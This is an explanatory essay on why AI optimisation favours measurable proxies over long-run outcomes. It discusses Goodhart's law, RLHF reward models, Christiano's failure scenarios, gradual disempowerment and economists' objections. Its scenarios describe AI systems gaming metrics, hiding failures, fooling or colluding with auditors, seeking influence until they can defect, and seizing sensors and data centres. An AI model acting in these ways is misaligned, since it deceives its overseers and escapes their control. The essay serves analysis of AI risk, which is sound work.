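# Optimising measurable short-run goals and judging long-run outcomes in powerful AI systems

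## Why reaching a measured goal differs from judging an outcome

People and organisations often pursue a goal by acting, measuring the result and doing more of whatever scored well. This works when the result appears soon and someone can put a number on it, as with clicks, sales, votes or a customer's rating. It works much less well for a good education or a wise choice of government, because no comparable number is available in time to guide the next attempt. The difference matters for AI because developers build AI systems largely by optimisation, which means choosing a score and having a computer adjust the system over a very large number of attempts to raise it. This can make a system extremely good at reaching a measured goal before anyone knows whether the results are what people wanted.

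In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano illustrates the difference with a voter, Bob, and a candidate, Alice. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and see which ones work, or can build a good model of his behaviour and search for actions that will lead him to vote for her. But Christiano writes that helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, meaning whether her election would help create the kind of society he wants, "can't be done by trial and error".

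### Two ways to win a vote

A campaign that relies on trial and error doesn't need to understand how Bob thinks or why a particular leaflet works. It sends twenty versions of a leaflet to voters who resemble him, counts how many in each group then say they will vote for Alice, drops the weak versions, writes variations on the strong ones and repeats. Because the ballot is secret, the campaign has to measure even this simple goal indirectly, through pledges or survey answers, but it can compare those with the results on election night.

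With prediction and search, the campaign tries most messages on a computer instead of on voters. It collects records of what voters heard and how they responded, fits a model that predicts the response to any message, and runs thousands of candidate messages through the model. Bob receives only the message with the best predicted result. Trial and error picks the action with the best measured result among those the campaign has tried, while prediction and search picks the one with the best predicted result among all those the computer can generate. Neither method takes into account whether Alice would govern well.

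Both methods depend on results that arrive quickly and can be scored. If the campaign judged its leaflets by the state of the country at the end of each four-year term, someone who votes for forty years would provide only ten rounds of trial and error. A predictive model has the same limitation, because it learns from completed cases and needs many recorded outcomes from conditions like the present ones. Where quick scores exist, AI can collect far more of them than a human canvasser. Forethought's *Project ideas*, a list of research proposals, raises the possibility that AI systems talking with people across the world could gain vastly more practice at persuasion than any human has had.

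Suppose a well-meaning adviser wants a score for helping Bob decide. She could ask him afterwards whether the conversation helped, but he might also say yes if it had flattered him or left him falsely certain. She could count how often her advice changes people's minds, but a change of mind may be a mistake. She could wait four years and ask whether he is glad of his vote, but by then a recession or a war may have outweighed anything Alice did, and Bob will never see the term that her opponent would have served. The adviser can check some things, such as how Alice voted on a particular bill, but Bob needed help judging what Alice's record implies for the society he wants.

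Christiano gives other examples. Reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty is easier to measure than increasing their knowledge of the world, and increasing their wealth on paper is easier to measure than increasing their effective control over resources. He says a helper pursuing the harder aims still has to learn from experience, but she must understand what she is doing and why it should turn out well to know what to learn from a new result.

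### Late, unmeasured and disputed outcomes

Zhou, Chen and He (2026) observe in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that current AI systems remain less reliable on tasks where the objective is "ambiguous, context-dependent, delayed, or only partially observable". These problems have different remedies, though they are easily grouped together as "hard to measure".

An outcome may be hard to judge only because it comes late. Zhou and colleagues mention a tutoring system that appears helpful while it weakens long-term learning. A pupil who gets her answers from such a tutor hands in better homework this week and does worse in next summer's exam. Any teacher can mark the exam, but by then the pupil has had a year of bad tutoring. The remedy is either to wait or to find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the exam result.

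Some outcomes leave no trace, so waiting doesn't make them easier to judge. A police force wants to prevent burglaries, but it has no record of the burglaries it prevented. It can count reported burglaries, but that count also falls when residents stop reporting them or officers stop writing the reports down. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, the American psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) described this as a general problem for public projects: so much else changes at the same time that people often cannot tell whether a project had any effect. He favoured experiments, though he conceded that they often reduce the ambiguity only slightly. The police force could get a partial comparison, for example, by introducing a new patrol in some districts and not others. Bob's question doesn't allow even that, because his country elects one government at a time.

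People may also disagree about what counts as a good outcome. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, uses the example of schooling, whose aims include satisfaction with life, fitness for the future job market, intellectual curiosity and informed citizens. These aims often conflict. If a daughter grows up to be a contented potter with a small income, her parents can agree on every fact about her life and still disagree about whether her school served her well. More measurement would not settle their disagreement. Manheim suggests structured discussion to find a result everyone can accept, rather than the best result by any one standard. He thinks applying a metric to incoherent goals is often worse than doing nothing.

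Bob faces all of these difficulties at once. Alice's term lasts for years, nobody will see what would have happened otherwise, and Bob and his neighbour want different societies. What Bob wants may also change by the end of the term, partly because of what Alice's campaign told him. A perfect forecast of national income in ten years would help with the delay, but it would not reduce the disagreement between Bob and his neighbour.

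### Targets, proxies and Goodhart's law

A *target* is the outcome people want, which may arrive late or be hard to measure. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity people use in place of the target, such as homework marks for learning.

Proxies are hard to avoid, and many work well. Zhou and colleagues propose a test for when a single score is good enough. It compares two rankings of the actions open to a system in a given situation, one by the score and one by human or institutional judgement. The score passes if the rankings agree closely on average, the highest-scoring action only rarely breaks a rule that applies in that situation, such as one protecting privacy, and both results nearly hold up under unusual or hostile conditions. The test lets people check whether to trust a proxy, but it assumes that somebody can supply the judgement to compare the score with. That assumption is reasonable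 for code or arithmetic, but no trustworthy judgement is available for Bob's vote.

The best-known warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to steer by the quantity of money in the economy to control inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. Britain had adopted a new system in 1971, and *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) called the experience of operating it troublesome. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart had drawn the general lesson that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. *Goodhart's law* (2018),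 a first-person account of the episode on a central-banking blog, describes the remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation.

Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the regularity can be genuine and still depend heavily on the institutions in force when people collected the data. The version of the law most people quote today is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her "target" is the proxy, the number that people chase.

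Campbell reached a similar conclusion from studying social programmes, and Manheim thinks he probably did so before Goodhart. Campbell argued that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors to teach struggling pupils and tied the fee to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought such tests might be good indicators under ordinary teaching aimed at general competence, but that tying payment to the scores spoiled them. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

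*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) works through the arithmetic of one such failure. A lender fits a scoring formula to honest records of past borrowers, then applies it to new applicants, who know the formula and can fake the traits it counts. If one unit of a trait adds β points to the score, and faking *a* units costs the applicant *ca*²/2, where *c* measures how hard the trait is to fake, then the applicant's net gain is β*a* − *ca*²/2. This is largest at *a* = β/*c*, where faking raises the score by β²/*c*. With β = 2 and *c* = 4, the applicant fakes half a unit and the score rises by one point. Doubling the trait's weight would quadruple that rise.

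In this simple case every applicant gains the same amount, so a lender who knows *c* can subtract it and predict as well as before, and the applicants have all paid to fake for no benefit. So a proxy under pressure can sometimes be repaired. To do this, the lender needs to know how people will respond and what faking costs them. The lender also needs old records of the true outcome, such as who repaid, and Bob's adviser has no records of that kind.

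Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and optimising a proxy can also bring the target closer. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi point to formal attempts to separate the useful cases from the harmful ones in *On the strength of Goodhart's law*. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort the failures into four forms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

### Where proxies enter a chatbot's training

Developers of a chatbot start with a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. They train it on examples of good answers so that it responds to requests in a suitable style. They then train it on human approval, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several answers to the same request, and the developers use these rankings to train a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts the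 score a person would give an answer. The chatbot then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

If the target is an answer that serves the user well, the procedure relies on two proxies. The rater's approval stands in for the user's benefit, and the reward model's prediction stands in for the rater's approval. The procedure also combines both ways of winning Bob's vote, since it builds a model of how people respond and then runs a huge number of trials against that model. *The Human at the Console*, a chapter of the online book *An Unverifiable World*, traces the technique to work that Christiano and his colleagues published in 2017.

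A rater may prefer an answer because it is truer, more cautious, shorter or more polite, and Zhou and colleagues object that a single score does not record these reasons. Training on that score may then reward an answer that is fluent and reassuring but false. In mathematics and programming, developers can also reward a system for a correct final answer or for code that passes its tests, so that the score does not depend on the rater's taste. They cannot do this when the consequences of an answer are delayed or only partly visible.

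Someone still has to decide whether an answer, an action or a whole system is acceptable. This *overseer* can be a person or a team, with or without help from other AI systems. A rater oversees single answers, typically before anyone has acted on them. The company that releases the chatbot oversees the finished system and may see more of what happens afterwards, but much of what it sees is again clicks, ratings and renewed subscriptions.

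### Four views of the gap

Writers disagree about how much the gap between reaching a measured goal and judging an outcome will matter as AI systems grow more powerful. Christiano expects machine learning to widen it until easily measured goals, rather than human intentions, determine the course of society. More optimistic writers expect capable AI systems and ordinary institutions to notice and correct proxies that go wrong. Others, drawing on statistics, argue that well-chosen early measurements can predict long-run outcomes closely enough to guide decisions. Still others would have overseers judge an AI system's plan and reasoning before the results are known, and reward the system based on that judgement.

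## The view that AI will favour whatever can be measured

In Part I of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes a society that loses control of its course without any AI system rebelling. He expects machine learning to make people far better at reaching goals they can measure quickly, while their ability to work out what they want, and whether they are getting it, falls behind.

He gives pairs of goals that he expects to diverge. One pair is persuading someone and helping him find out what is true, which is the difference between Alice's campaign and Bob's adviser. Another is reducing reported crimes and reducing actual crimes. In a third pair, someone's reported satisfaction with life may rise because her life has improved or because she has learned to expect less. The easy goal and the hard one often improve together at first, which is why people adopt the easy one.

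### The argument in five premises

Christiano tells this mostly as a story, but the argument underneath can stand as five premises.

1. Measured goals are easier to pursue than unmeasured ones. Christiano takes this to be true already, and Campbell's examples from public programmes support him. If it were false, because someone had found a way to teach judgement about long-run outcomes as cheaply as the pursuit of clicks, better optimisation would serve people's considered aims as well as their scores, and the argument would never start. Taken alone, the premise predicts only the familiar troubles with quotas and exam results, which societies have lived with for a long time.

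2. Machine learning widens the advantage, because it lets people try a huge number of strategies. Suppose campaign messages differ in the support they win along a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the campaign can measure each message exactly. The best of ten messages will on average beat a typical one by about 1.5 points, and the best of a million by about 4.9. An adviser who waits four years for each result never gets far beyond ten. (The gain also flattens out, since a hundred thousand times as many trials only triples it.) If machine learning improved people's judgement just as fast, human deliberation would keep its present influence and today's problems with proxies would continue without growing. The premise is about relative strength, so AI could make everyone wiser and the gap would still widen if it helped advertisers more.

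3. Those who pursue measured goals gain resources and influence. Christiano doesn't defend this separately, but he relies on it when he predicts that states which slow down will fall behind economically and militarily. Without such an advantage, bad proxies would do local damage. A town unhappy with its automated school could copy a better one next door, and society as a whole would not lose its way.

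4. People repair bad proxies for a while. They notice the problem, improve the measure and forbid the worst abuses. This concedes a good deal to optimists, and it explains why Christiano expects a slow decline. If people could not repair anything, failures would pile up early and in plain sight, while it was still fairly easy to switch the systems off.

5. The repair work becomes too complex for unaided human reasoning, and people hand it to systems that pursue a measured goal of their own. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a recorded talk, gives reasons to expect the complexity. AI systems will have seen far more data about their particular field than any human has, and they will be fast and numerous. Today a person who puts an AI system to work often has to understand the field well, but he thinks people are likely to automate that task too.

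The conclusion depends most on the fifth premise. If people could keep understanding these systems well enough to correct them, they would go on repairing them indefinitely and the slow decline would not happen. Repairs could also keep pace if people needed AI helpers but knew how to train them to explain what was going on, rather than to score well on some test of explanation. Christiano offers a mechanism but no data, and no society is yet automated enough to test it.

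### A police force under the five premises

Christiano describes the beginning and end of this process in law enforcement. At first, the police reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security. Eventually they do so by creating a false sense of security, hiding their failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens. A hypothetical city can illustrate the steps in between.

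A city gives its police an AI system that assigns patrols and handles contact with the public. It scores the system on the number of complaints and on a monthly survey of how safe residents feel. At first the system improves both numbers by reducing crime, because the surest way to get fewer complaints about burglary is to have fewer burglaries. Once crime becomes harder to reduce, the system finds by trial and error that a longer complaint form lowers the number of complaints, and that a reassuring text message the day before the survey raises the safety score. The system need not intend to deceive anyone, since training keeps whatever scored well. After a journalist notices, the council bans the messages, shortens the form and adds insurance claims as a further check. For some years the city has better policing than before.

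Each repair adds measures, until no councillor can follow how they all interact. The council buys an AI auditor and trains it on past cases in which investigators confirmed that a figure was misleading. The auditor becomes very good at catching the kinds of tricks that people have uncovered before. Tricks that nobody uncovered appear in its training data only as records marked honest. Because the auditor now helps to score the patrol system, the system scores best when it uses tricks of this undetected kind. A resident who suspects that something is wrong has to make the case despite falling complaints, a good survey and a clean audit.

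### Why nobody may notice, and how influence-seeking systems differ

Christiano thinks there may be no single point at which most people agree that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while. The early signs of lost control will also resemble familiar problems, such as corporate lobbying or officials who serve themselves. Educated people will be able to argue in good faith about whether the purposes AI systems pursue are any worse than those of shareholders. Many others will have a vague sense that something is wrong and may back movements for reform, but he expects these to be poorly directed. Looking prosperous is also an easily measured goal, so pursuing it can distort the evidence people would use to judge the situation. He expects legislation, for instance, to become good at seeming to solve problems, partly by weakening people's ability to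 perceive them.

Part II of the same essay describes a different failure, in which AI systems seek influence for themselves. Training tries out many patterns of behaviour and keeps those that perform well. A system that sought influence would perform well, because doing so would lead people to use and trust it. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, though he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default. They would behave helpfully until people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. Then, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, they would stop cooperating.

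In Part I the systems keep pursuing the scores people gave them, so a better score would improve their behaviour. The influence-seeking systems in Part II would treat a better score as one more test to pass. Part II, at least in its main version, also ends in a breakdown that people could hardly miss. Christiano admits that the boundary between the two parts is blurry, since a system pursuing a proxy that has broken down completely may look the same from outside as one that was never pursuing the proxy. Influence-seeking systems could also arise in the world of Part I and turn its slow decline into a sudden loss of control.

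### The 2021 story

Christiano described the repair stage in much more detail in an April 2021 story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In the story, alignment is somewhat harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expected. He placed each at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations.

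AI systems in the story run factories, investment funds and military procurement. At first people approve designs that look good to them. Once they can't tell what the robots in a new factory are doing or why, they judge by results instead. Investment accounts grow, the products sell, and American cities survive the war games. But results mislead people too. An AI adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output. In one war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as the drones can corrupt communications from it so that everything appears fine.

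People correct these failures fairly easily. They penalise a system when they later discover a fraud, replace inflated figures with corrected ones and check on the city by satellite. The systems learn to treat this quarter's figures as a sign of whether anything will look wrong next year, so they start to work towards that later, better measure and their behaviour improves. People then audit the auditors and install so many cameras that tampering with one would show up on a hundred others.

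Meanwhile, AI systems take over building and maintaining the cameras. For a time, watchdog systems can still explain which developments are dangerous, and people act on the warnings. Later, auditors trained to be sceptical always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people would understand, while other auditors always report that all is well, so people stop listening. Eventually the AI systems seize the sensors and data centres, fill the records with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Christiano explains that any new sensor built by AI must "optimize some metric we can already measure". Adding to the list of things to measure takes human foresight, which by then is far too slow.

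The story therefore answers an obvious reply to Part I, that people could wait longer before scoring a system. In the story, waiting helps a great deal for years, but it eventually fails because the later score is still a record, and a capable enough system can make a record look right.

Christiano gives several reasons to doubt the story. It assumes roughly three years between the world becoming "kind of weird" and runaway technological change, and he would find it much less frightening if progress were slower, because people would have time to solve the problems. He doubts that society would be as competent and united as the story assumes, and suggests that fraud and theft by AI systems might produce an obvious mess much earlier. The story also leaves out the huge amount of AI-assisted safety research he would expect then. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, released in December 2021,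 he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That estimate already allows for the chance that alignment succeeds, and it isn't specific to the measurement problem.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Christiano's argument starts from the difficulty of measurement. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people. Jan Kulveit's short answer, in his follow-up essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), is that people have been extremely useful to them. A state funded by income tax needs citizens who can work, and a company needs staff. As AI replaces human labour and thought, people lose this influence, and voting and consumer choice weaken too. Losing influence in one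 area speeds up its loss in others, because economic power shapes both culture and politics.

This argument would hold even if the first two premises of Christiano's argument were false. A government that could measure its citizens' welfare perfectly would still have less reason to improve it once the government no longer needed them. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed the co-author David Duvenaud in August 2025, describes the claim as holding even if every AI does exactly what it is told. The two arguments overlap when an institution's goals already differ from what people want, because AI systems may then pursue those goals more aggressively than human staff would.

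The AI researcher Tom Davidson makes the main published objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that the convincing versions of the scenario either need misaligned AI or end with power concentrated in the hands of some humans. People who lose their wages may still own capital, and AI systems can invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could take more than half in tax. Davidson also asks how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose control if they had truthful, superhumanly capable assistants to warn them. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

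Kulveit replied in the comments that this depends on what "aligned" means. He thinks the scenario works with AI systems that do what their developers want and approve of, but not with systems that carry out humanity's considered wishes. Property and taxes exist because a state enforces them, so Davidson's remedies rely more on the state just as it loses its reasons to care about citizens. Kulveit's earlier essay complained that people habitually shift the burden this way, from the economy to the state and then to culture, although reduced dependence on humans weakens all three. He also doubts that people at the top stay in charge. The King has little say over Britain's customs service, even though it still collects revenue in his name.

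Another commenter objected that English and French kings lost much of their power through rebellion and execution, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. Davidson asked why leaders would not see the change coming and adjust the AI systems' goals. Kulveit's reply does not explain this in detail, so the case for every human losing power remains weak. The case for most people losing power is stronger, and Davidson finds it much more convincing that these pressures would disempower the majority while owners of capital and AI stayed in control. A voter such as Bob would lose his influence under either account.

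Davidson's attempt at the best version of the scenario with alignment solved again relies on measurement. In it, AI companies could make truthful assistants but don't, because users dislike hard truths in the short term and the market responds to that dislike, even where the truth would benefit users later. He found this more persuasive than he had expected, but still not a large risk. He argues that systems will need to be truthful wherever people can check them, and that this truthfulness might well carry over to other questions.

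### Restatements and criticism in 2026

Richard Ngo, who has also published an objection to Christiano's Part I, made a parallel argument in his March 2026 essay *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*. Ngo argues that the short-term benefits of efficiency are easy to see and count, while the long-term benefits of autonomy are not. By autonomy he means roughly the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others are hostile. The clearest of his five examples is free trade. Moving American manufacturing abroad brought economic gains, but it also left most military supply chains dependent on production in China, a dependence that matters most in a conflict.

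Ngo's essay uses cases that involve no machine learning to support the premises that measurable goals are easier to pursue and that those who pursue them gain an advantage. He offers these cases as ideas to consider, not as proof. His argument is distinct from that of Christiano, whom he counts among the thinkers who rely heavily on economic ideas. In the case of higher education, Ngo would prefer the more efficient outcome, with far fewer people attending university. He also grants that forecasters who think in economic terms did well in predicting how AI would spread and how much investment it would attract.

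The most recent academic criticism applies to gradual scenarios in general. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the work of Kulveit and his colleagues and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes the risks worse. In his view they leave out how people interpret a new technology, organise against it and come into conflict over it, any of which could slow or reverse the trend. The blog essay *All Watched Over* (2026) similarly treats concentrated power as a possible default that people and legislators can still reject.

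Christiano allowed for resistance, but he predicted that reformers would be badly directed and that cautious states would fall behind. Jedlička describes his own historical comparisons as mainly heuristic, so they can't show that resistance to AI would succeed. They are still a reason to ask for evidence that it would fail, and neither the 2019 essay nor the 2021 story provides any.

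## The view that capable systems and ordinary institutions will correct the bias

Many of Christiano's critics accept that measurable goals are easier to pursue but doubt that this advantage will grow until people can no longer correct it. People have rejected absurd answers from computers before, and customers can leave a firm that serves them badly. A capable AI system may understand both what people meant by an instruction and how they will score the result. People could also use AI for work they can check and keep the long-run decisions for themselves.

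### George Dantzig's diet

In 1947 the American mathematician George Dantzig developed the simplex algorithm, a practical way to solve linear programs. Solving a linear program means finding the amounts of various things that make some total as large or as small as possible within stated limits. A standard example is finding the cheapest diet that provides enough of every nutrient. An early version of the diet problem had 77 variables and nine constraints, and solving it on hand-operated desk calculators took about 120 days of labour.

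*When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (Conversable Economist, 2025) retells a story from Dantzig's essay *The Diet Problem* (1990) about trying the method on himself. Dantzig told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The computer's answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more failures, he settled for a common-sense diet.

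An early critic of Christiano's essay argued in 2019 that people usually find the limits of a new method without much harm, because they try it on everything, notice where it fails and stop using it there. The critic's example was computers, which can only handle problems reduced to arithmetic. The critic thinks people have basically used computers for the problems they wanted to solve and still value things computers can't handle, such as love, honour and justice, although someone in 1950 might have worried that computers would make society forget about them.

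Dantzig's mistakes were unusually easy to catch, though, because he saw the menu before he ate anything and already knew what a reasonable dinner looked like. If the computer had recommended tasty, affordable meals that damaged his arteries over thirty years, he would have had no reason to reject them. One commenter argued that early algorithms gave recommendations people could ignore, so finding their failures did little harm, whereas a system that acts on its own may do something unexpected before anyone notices. Another commenter thought Christiano's scenario would only apply once AI was responsible for more than about 90% of the economy. If so, neither side has a close historical precedent.

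The critic also asked why the predicted decline wasn't visible at the end of the 2010s, when companies already used a lot of machine learning. That objection is weaker now that researchers have shown models learning to exploit flawed measures, although a model gaming a test is a much smaller failure than a society losing control of its course.

A third objection is that machine learning might favour problems with plenty of data, rather than measurable problems as such. Anyone can look up a country's national income, but there are at most a few hundred yearly figures for it, far too few to train a large model. The objection seems right but incomplete. Alice's campaign has an advantage over Bob's adviser because voters' responses are quick and plentiful as well as easy to count. A commenter replied that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, would probably overcome most of its other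 limits. He also expected models to learn to do what people mean, but thought this was where they were most likely to fail.

### Whether competition punishes short-sighted firms

Richard Ngo published a longer criticism of Christiano's argument in 2021, and the two then debated it in the comments. Ngo argued that chasing easy measurements helps a firm win only if its success depends on people who look at those measurements. Otherwise, chasing them harms the firm. By his account, a firm that pursues revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that pursues sustainable growth, and a firm that maximises short-run customer retention loses customers in the long run. He also argued that a company whose staff hold beliefs that are correct in easily measured ways will lose to one whose staff think in useful ways.

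He allowed for an exception when a firm's survival depends on politicians who look only at simple figures, because the firm that games the figures will then do better. But he thought politicians face little pressure of this kind, since they routinely ignore economists' advice on how to raise national income. He described most key institutions as nearly invulnerable to too much optimisation, and he would have been glad to see voters examine laws closely enough that politicians had to optimise them at all.

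Christiano replied that long-run profit, user growth and survival are also easily measured goals, and that firms do well partly because these goals are closely connected to shorter-run ones, such as this quarter's sales. He had not claimed that firms look only at the next quarter, and his claim doesn't depend on competition becoming fiercer.

Suppose one AI tutoring company maximises this month's new subscriptions and another maximises renewals over five years. Parents eventually tire of the first company's free gifts and exaggerated claims, so the second company wins, as Ngo predicts. But parents renew when they believe their children are learning. If they can't tell whether a child understands algebra or has only become good at the tutor's own quizzes, the second company has an incentive to keep producing convincing quiz results. Competition has then replaced a short-run proxy with a long-run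 one, and it brings the companies closer to teaching children well only as far as parents can judge learning.

Ngo was also confident because new technologies usually do much more good than harm, and people tend to restrict the uses that are clearly bad for them. Google's search engine mostly optimises things that are easy to measure, but it has given people far better access to information. AI could likewise help governments analyse an economy that is largely opaque to them today. He also thought a disaster on the scale Christiano describes would create unprecedented support for stopping its cause.

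Christiano agreed that AI could bring enormous benefits, including better human reasoning, but worried that people's share of influence over the future could fall even while everyone became better informed. Ngo answered that someone could have made the same complaint a few centuries ago about machines replacing human muscle. Christiano thought the comparison failed because people can use physical power for any long-run goal, whereas automated reasoning may work better for some long-run goals than for others. For example, an engine will carry bricks to a school or a casino equally well, but a system that learned from clicks may be much better at filling the casino than the school.

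### Economists on clever agents

The economist Robin Hanson objected that Christiano was describing the principal-agent problem, which economists already understand. When someone (the principal) pays an agent, such as a manager or a lawyer, to act on his behalf, he can't see everything the agent knows and does. This lets the agent earn more than the job would otherwise require, and economists call the extra income an agency rent. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that these rents should grow roughly in proportion to the work. If AI systems do twice as much for people, people may lose twice as much to their agents' failings, but they will still be better off.

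According to Hanson, economists have found that agency problems get worse when agents can hide more, when results are noisier and when agents can coordinate more easily. They have not found that smarter agents make these problems worse, all else equal. Most of their models assume perfectly rational agents, and the predicted losses are usually modest. Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom, and says it is far from obvious that the child would do better with stupid managers.

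In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson put the objection to Christiano, who replied that his scenario doesn't need unusually high rents. AI systems could grow rich on ordinary rents, and people would lose relative influence while also becoming richer. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Suppose people's combined income rises from 100 to 150 while the income of AI systems rises from 0 to 300. People are 50% richer, but they now receive only a third of the total. Models of agency rents can help estimate how much the AI systems would earn, but they don't predict what the systems would do with it.

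Carlier and Davidson also doubt that Hanson's literature covers the relevant case. They searched widely and consulted specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Almost all the models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out unforeseen tricks. In a rare model without this assumption, an employer doesn't know that a worker can improve short-run performance in ways that reduce the employer's future benefit. The worker does so, and the employer loses. Economists seldom study such cases because the conclusion follows directly from the assumption.

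Economists' models also usually assume that courts can enforce contracts. The young king's clever manager has to worry about the royal guard, which may be why he serves the child well. A commenter on *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, a reply to Hanson, said that Hanson had asked whether AI agents would be dangerous on average, when the more important question was whether at least one powerful agent would be. Hanson's argument shows that intelligence alone needn't make an agent harmful, but not that people could supervise an agent whose options they can't list. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) still uses principal-agent theory, along with the law of agency, to analyse AI systems that carry out complex tasks with little human involvement.

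### Paying for one task out of two

One part of this economic work bears directly on proxies. In the standard theory, performance pay makes people work harder but also exposes them to risk, since results depend partly on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, observed that this theory doesn't easily explain why so many employment contracts specify a fixed wage. Part of their explanation is that most jobs involve several tasks, and strong performance pay for the tasks an employer can measure draws effort away from those it can't.

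A simplified version of their model shows how this works. A teacher spends *t*₁ hours a day on test practice, which the school can measure through test scores, and *t*₂ hours teaching pupils to reason, which it can't measure. Her personal cost of doing this, expressed in money, is

½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂² + ½*t*₁*t*₂ − 6(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

The squared terms mean that each extra hour on a task is more tiring than the last. The term with both *t*₁ and *t*₂ means that time spent on one task makes the other more tiring. The final term is the satisfaction she gets from teaching, which is why she will work some hours without a bonus.

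On a fixed salary, she works four hours on each task, because beyond that another hour of either is no longer worth it to her. If the school pays a bonus of *a* for each hour of test practice, she spends *t*₁ = 4 + 4*a*/3 hours on test practice and *t*₂ = 4 − 2*a*/3 hours on reasoning. With a bonus of 3, she spends eight hours on test practice and two on reasoning.

Suppose an hour of test practice is worth 3 to the school and an hour of reasoning is worth 6. Without the bonus, the teacher spends four hours on each, and the teaching is worth 4 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 36. With the bonus, she spends eight hours on test practice and two on reasoning, and the teaching is worth 8 × 3 + 2 × 6 = 36. The measured work has doubled, but the pupils are no better off overall. The burden on the teacher has risen by 6, because she works two more hours and divides her time less evenly.

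The best bonus in this example equals the value of an hour of test practice minus half the value of an hour of reasoning. That is 3 − 3 = 0, so the school should pay a fixed salary. If an hour of reasoning were worth only 2, the best bonus would be 2. If it were worth more than 6, the school should discourage test practice. The fixed salary is best even though the school measures test practice perfectly and the teacher responds strongly to money. Holmstrom and Milgrom say their model can explain this combination. If the best bonus were above zero, noisy measurement would reduce it, because the bonus would then expose the teacher to more risk.

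The model supports the optimists' view because it describes a correction that ordinary employers already make. Even without a perfect measure of good teaching, they can pursue the imperfect one less hard. A developer could similarly give less weight to a score during training, or stop training earlier.

However, the school has to know that reasoning matters and roughly how much it is worth. The fixed salary also works only because the teacher likes teaching. If the 6 in her cost formula were 0, she would do nothing without a bonus and only test practice with one. A developer who relies on weak incentives also needs an AI system that will do the unmeasured part of a job without a reward for it. Ngo and Christiano disagree about whether training on measurable tasks would produce such a system.

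### What a system learns from short tasks

Ngo first questioned whether narrow systems could do what Christiano describes. A police system that hides its failures from every survey must predict what journalists, courts and hostile politicians will do months ahead. Nobody could teach it this by rewarding individual extortion attempts and waiting to see which led to arrests. Its reasoning would need to be about as broad as a person's. But people can follow a vague instruction after very few examples, so Ngo thought a system with such broad reasoning could also learn a vague goal such as making the city safer.

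He then argued that Christiano might be contradicting himself. Christiano had said that trial and error can't achieve certain goals because they require understanding what one is doing. But the systems Christiano feared would understand the world in detail, so they would not need to work by trial and error.

Christiano agreed about the systems but said the argument still applied to the people who build them: "it's only us who are operating by trial and error". Developers don't understand what a system is doing inside, so they choose among systems by looking at results. A system that understands Bob well could use that understanding to inform him or to manipulate him. If developers keep whichever system gets the most votes for Alice, they can't be sure it will inform him, however well it understands him.

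Ngo answered that developers can't run much trial and error on tasks that take years, so they will train systems on short tasks and rely on what the systems learned to carry over to long ones. He thinks a police system is unlikely to carry over a goal of reducing reports of crime, because doing that for ten minutes has little in common with doing it for ten years. It is more likely to carry over a general motivation to follow instructions, because developers can provide an enormous variety of example instructions, and following instructions doesn't especially favour goals that are easy to measure.

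Christiano thought the same training would fit equally well whether a system learned to follow the spirit of its instructions or to do whatever the person giving them would rate highly. Both lessons lead to the same action whenever the rater judges correctly. When it is possible to fool the rater, a system that seeks high ratings scores better in training than one that follows the spirit of the instructions. He accepted that systems might generalise from short tasks to long ones, and said that many machine learning researchers expect this. But he thought it "completely unclear" whether systems would also generalise from measurable goals to unmeasurable ones.

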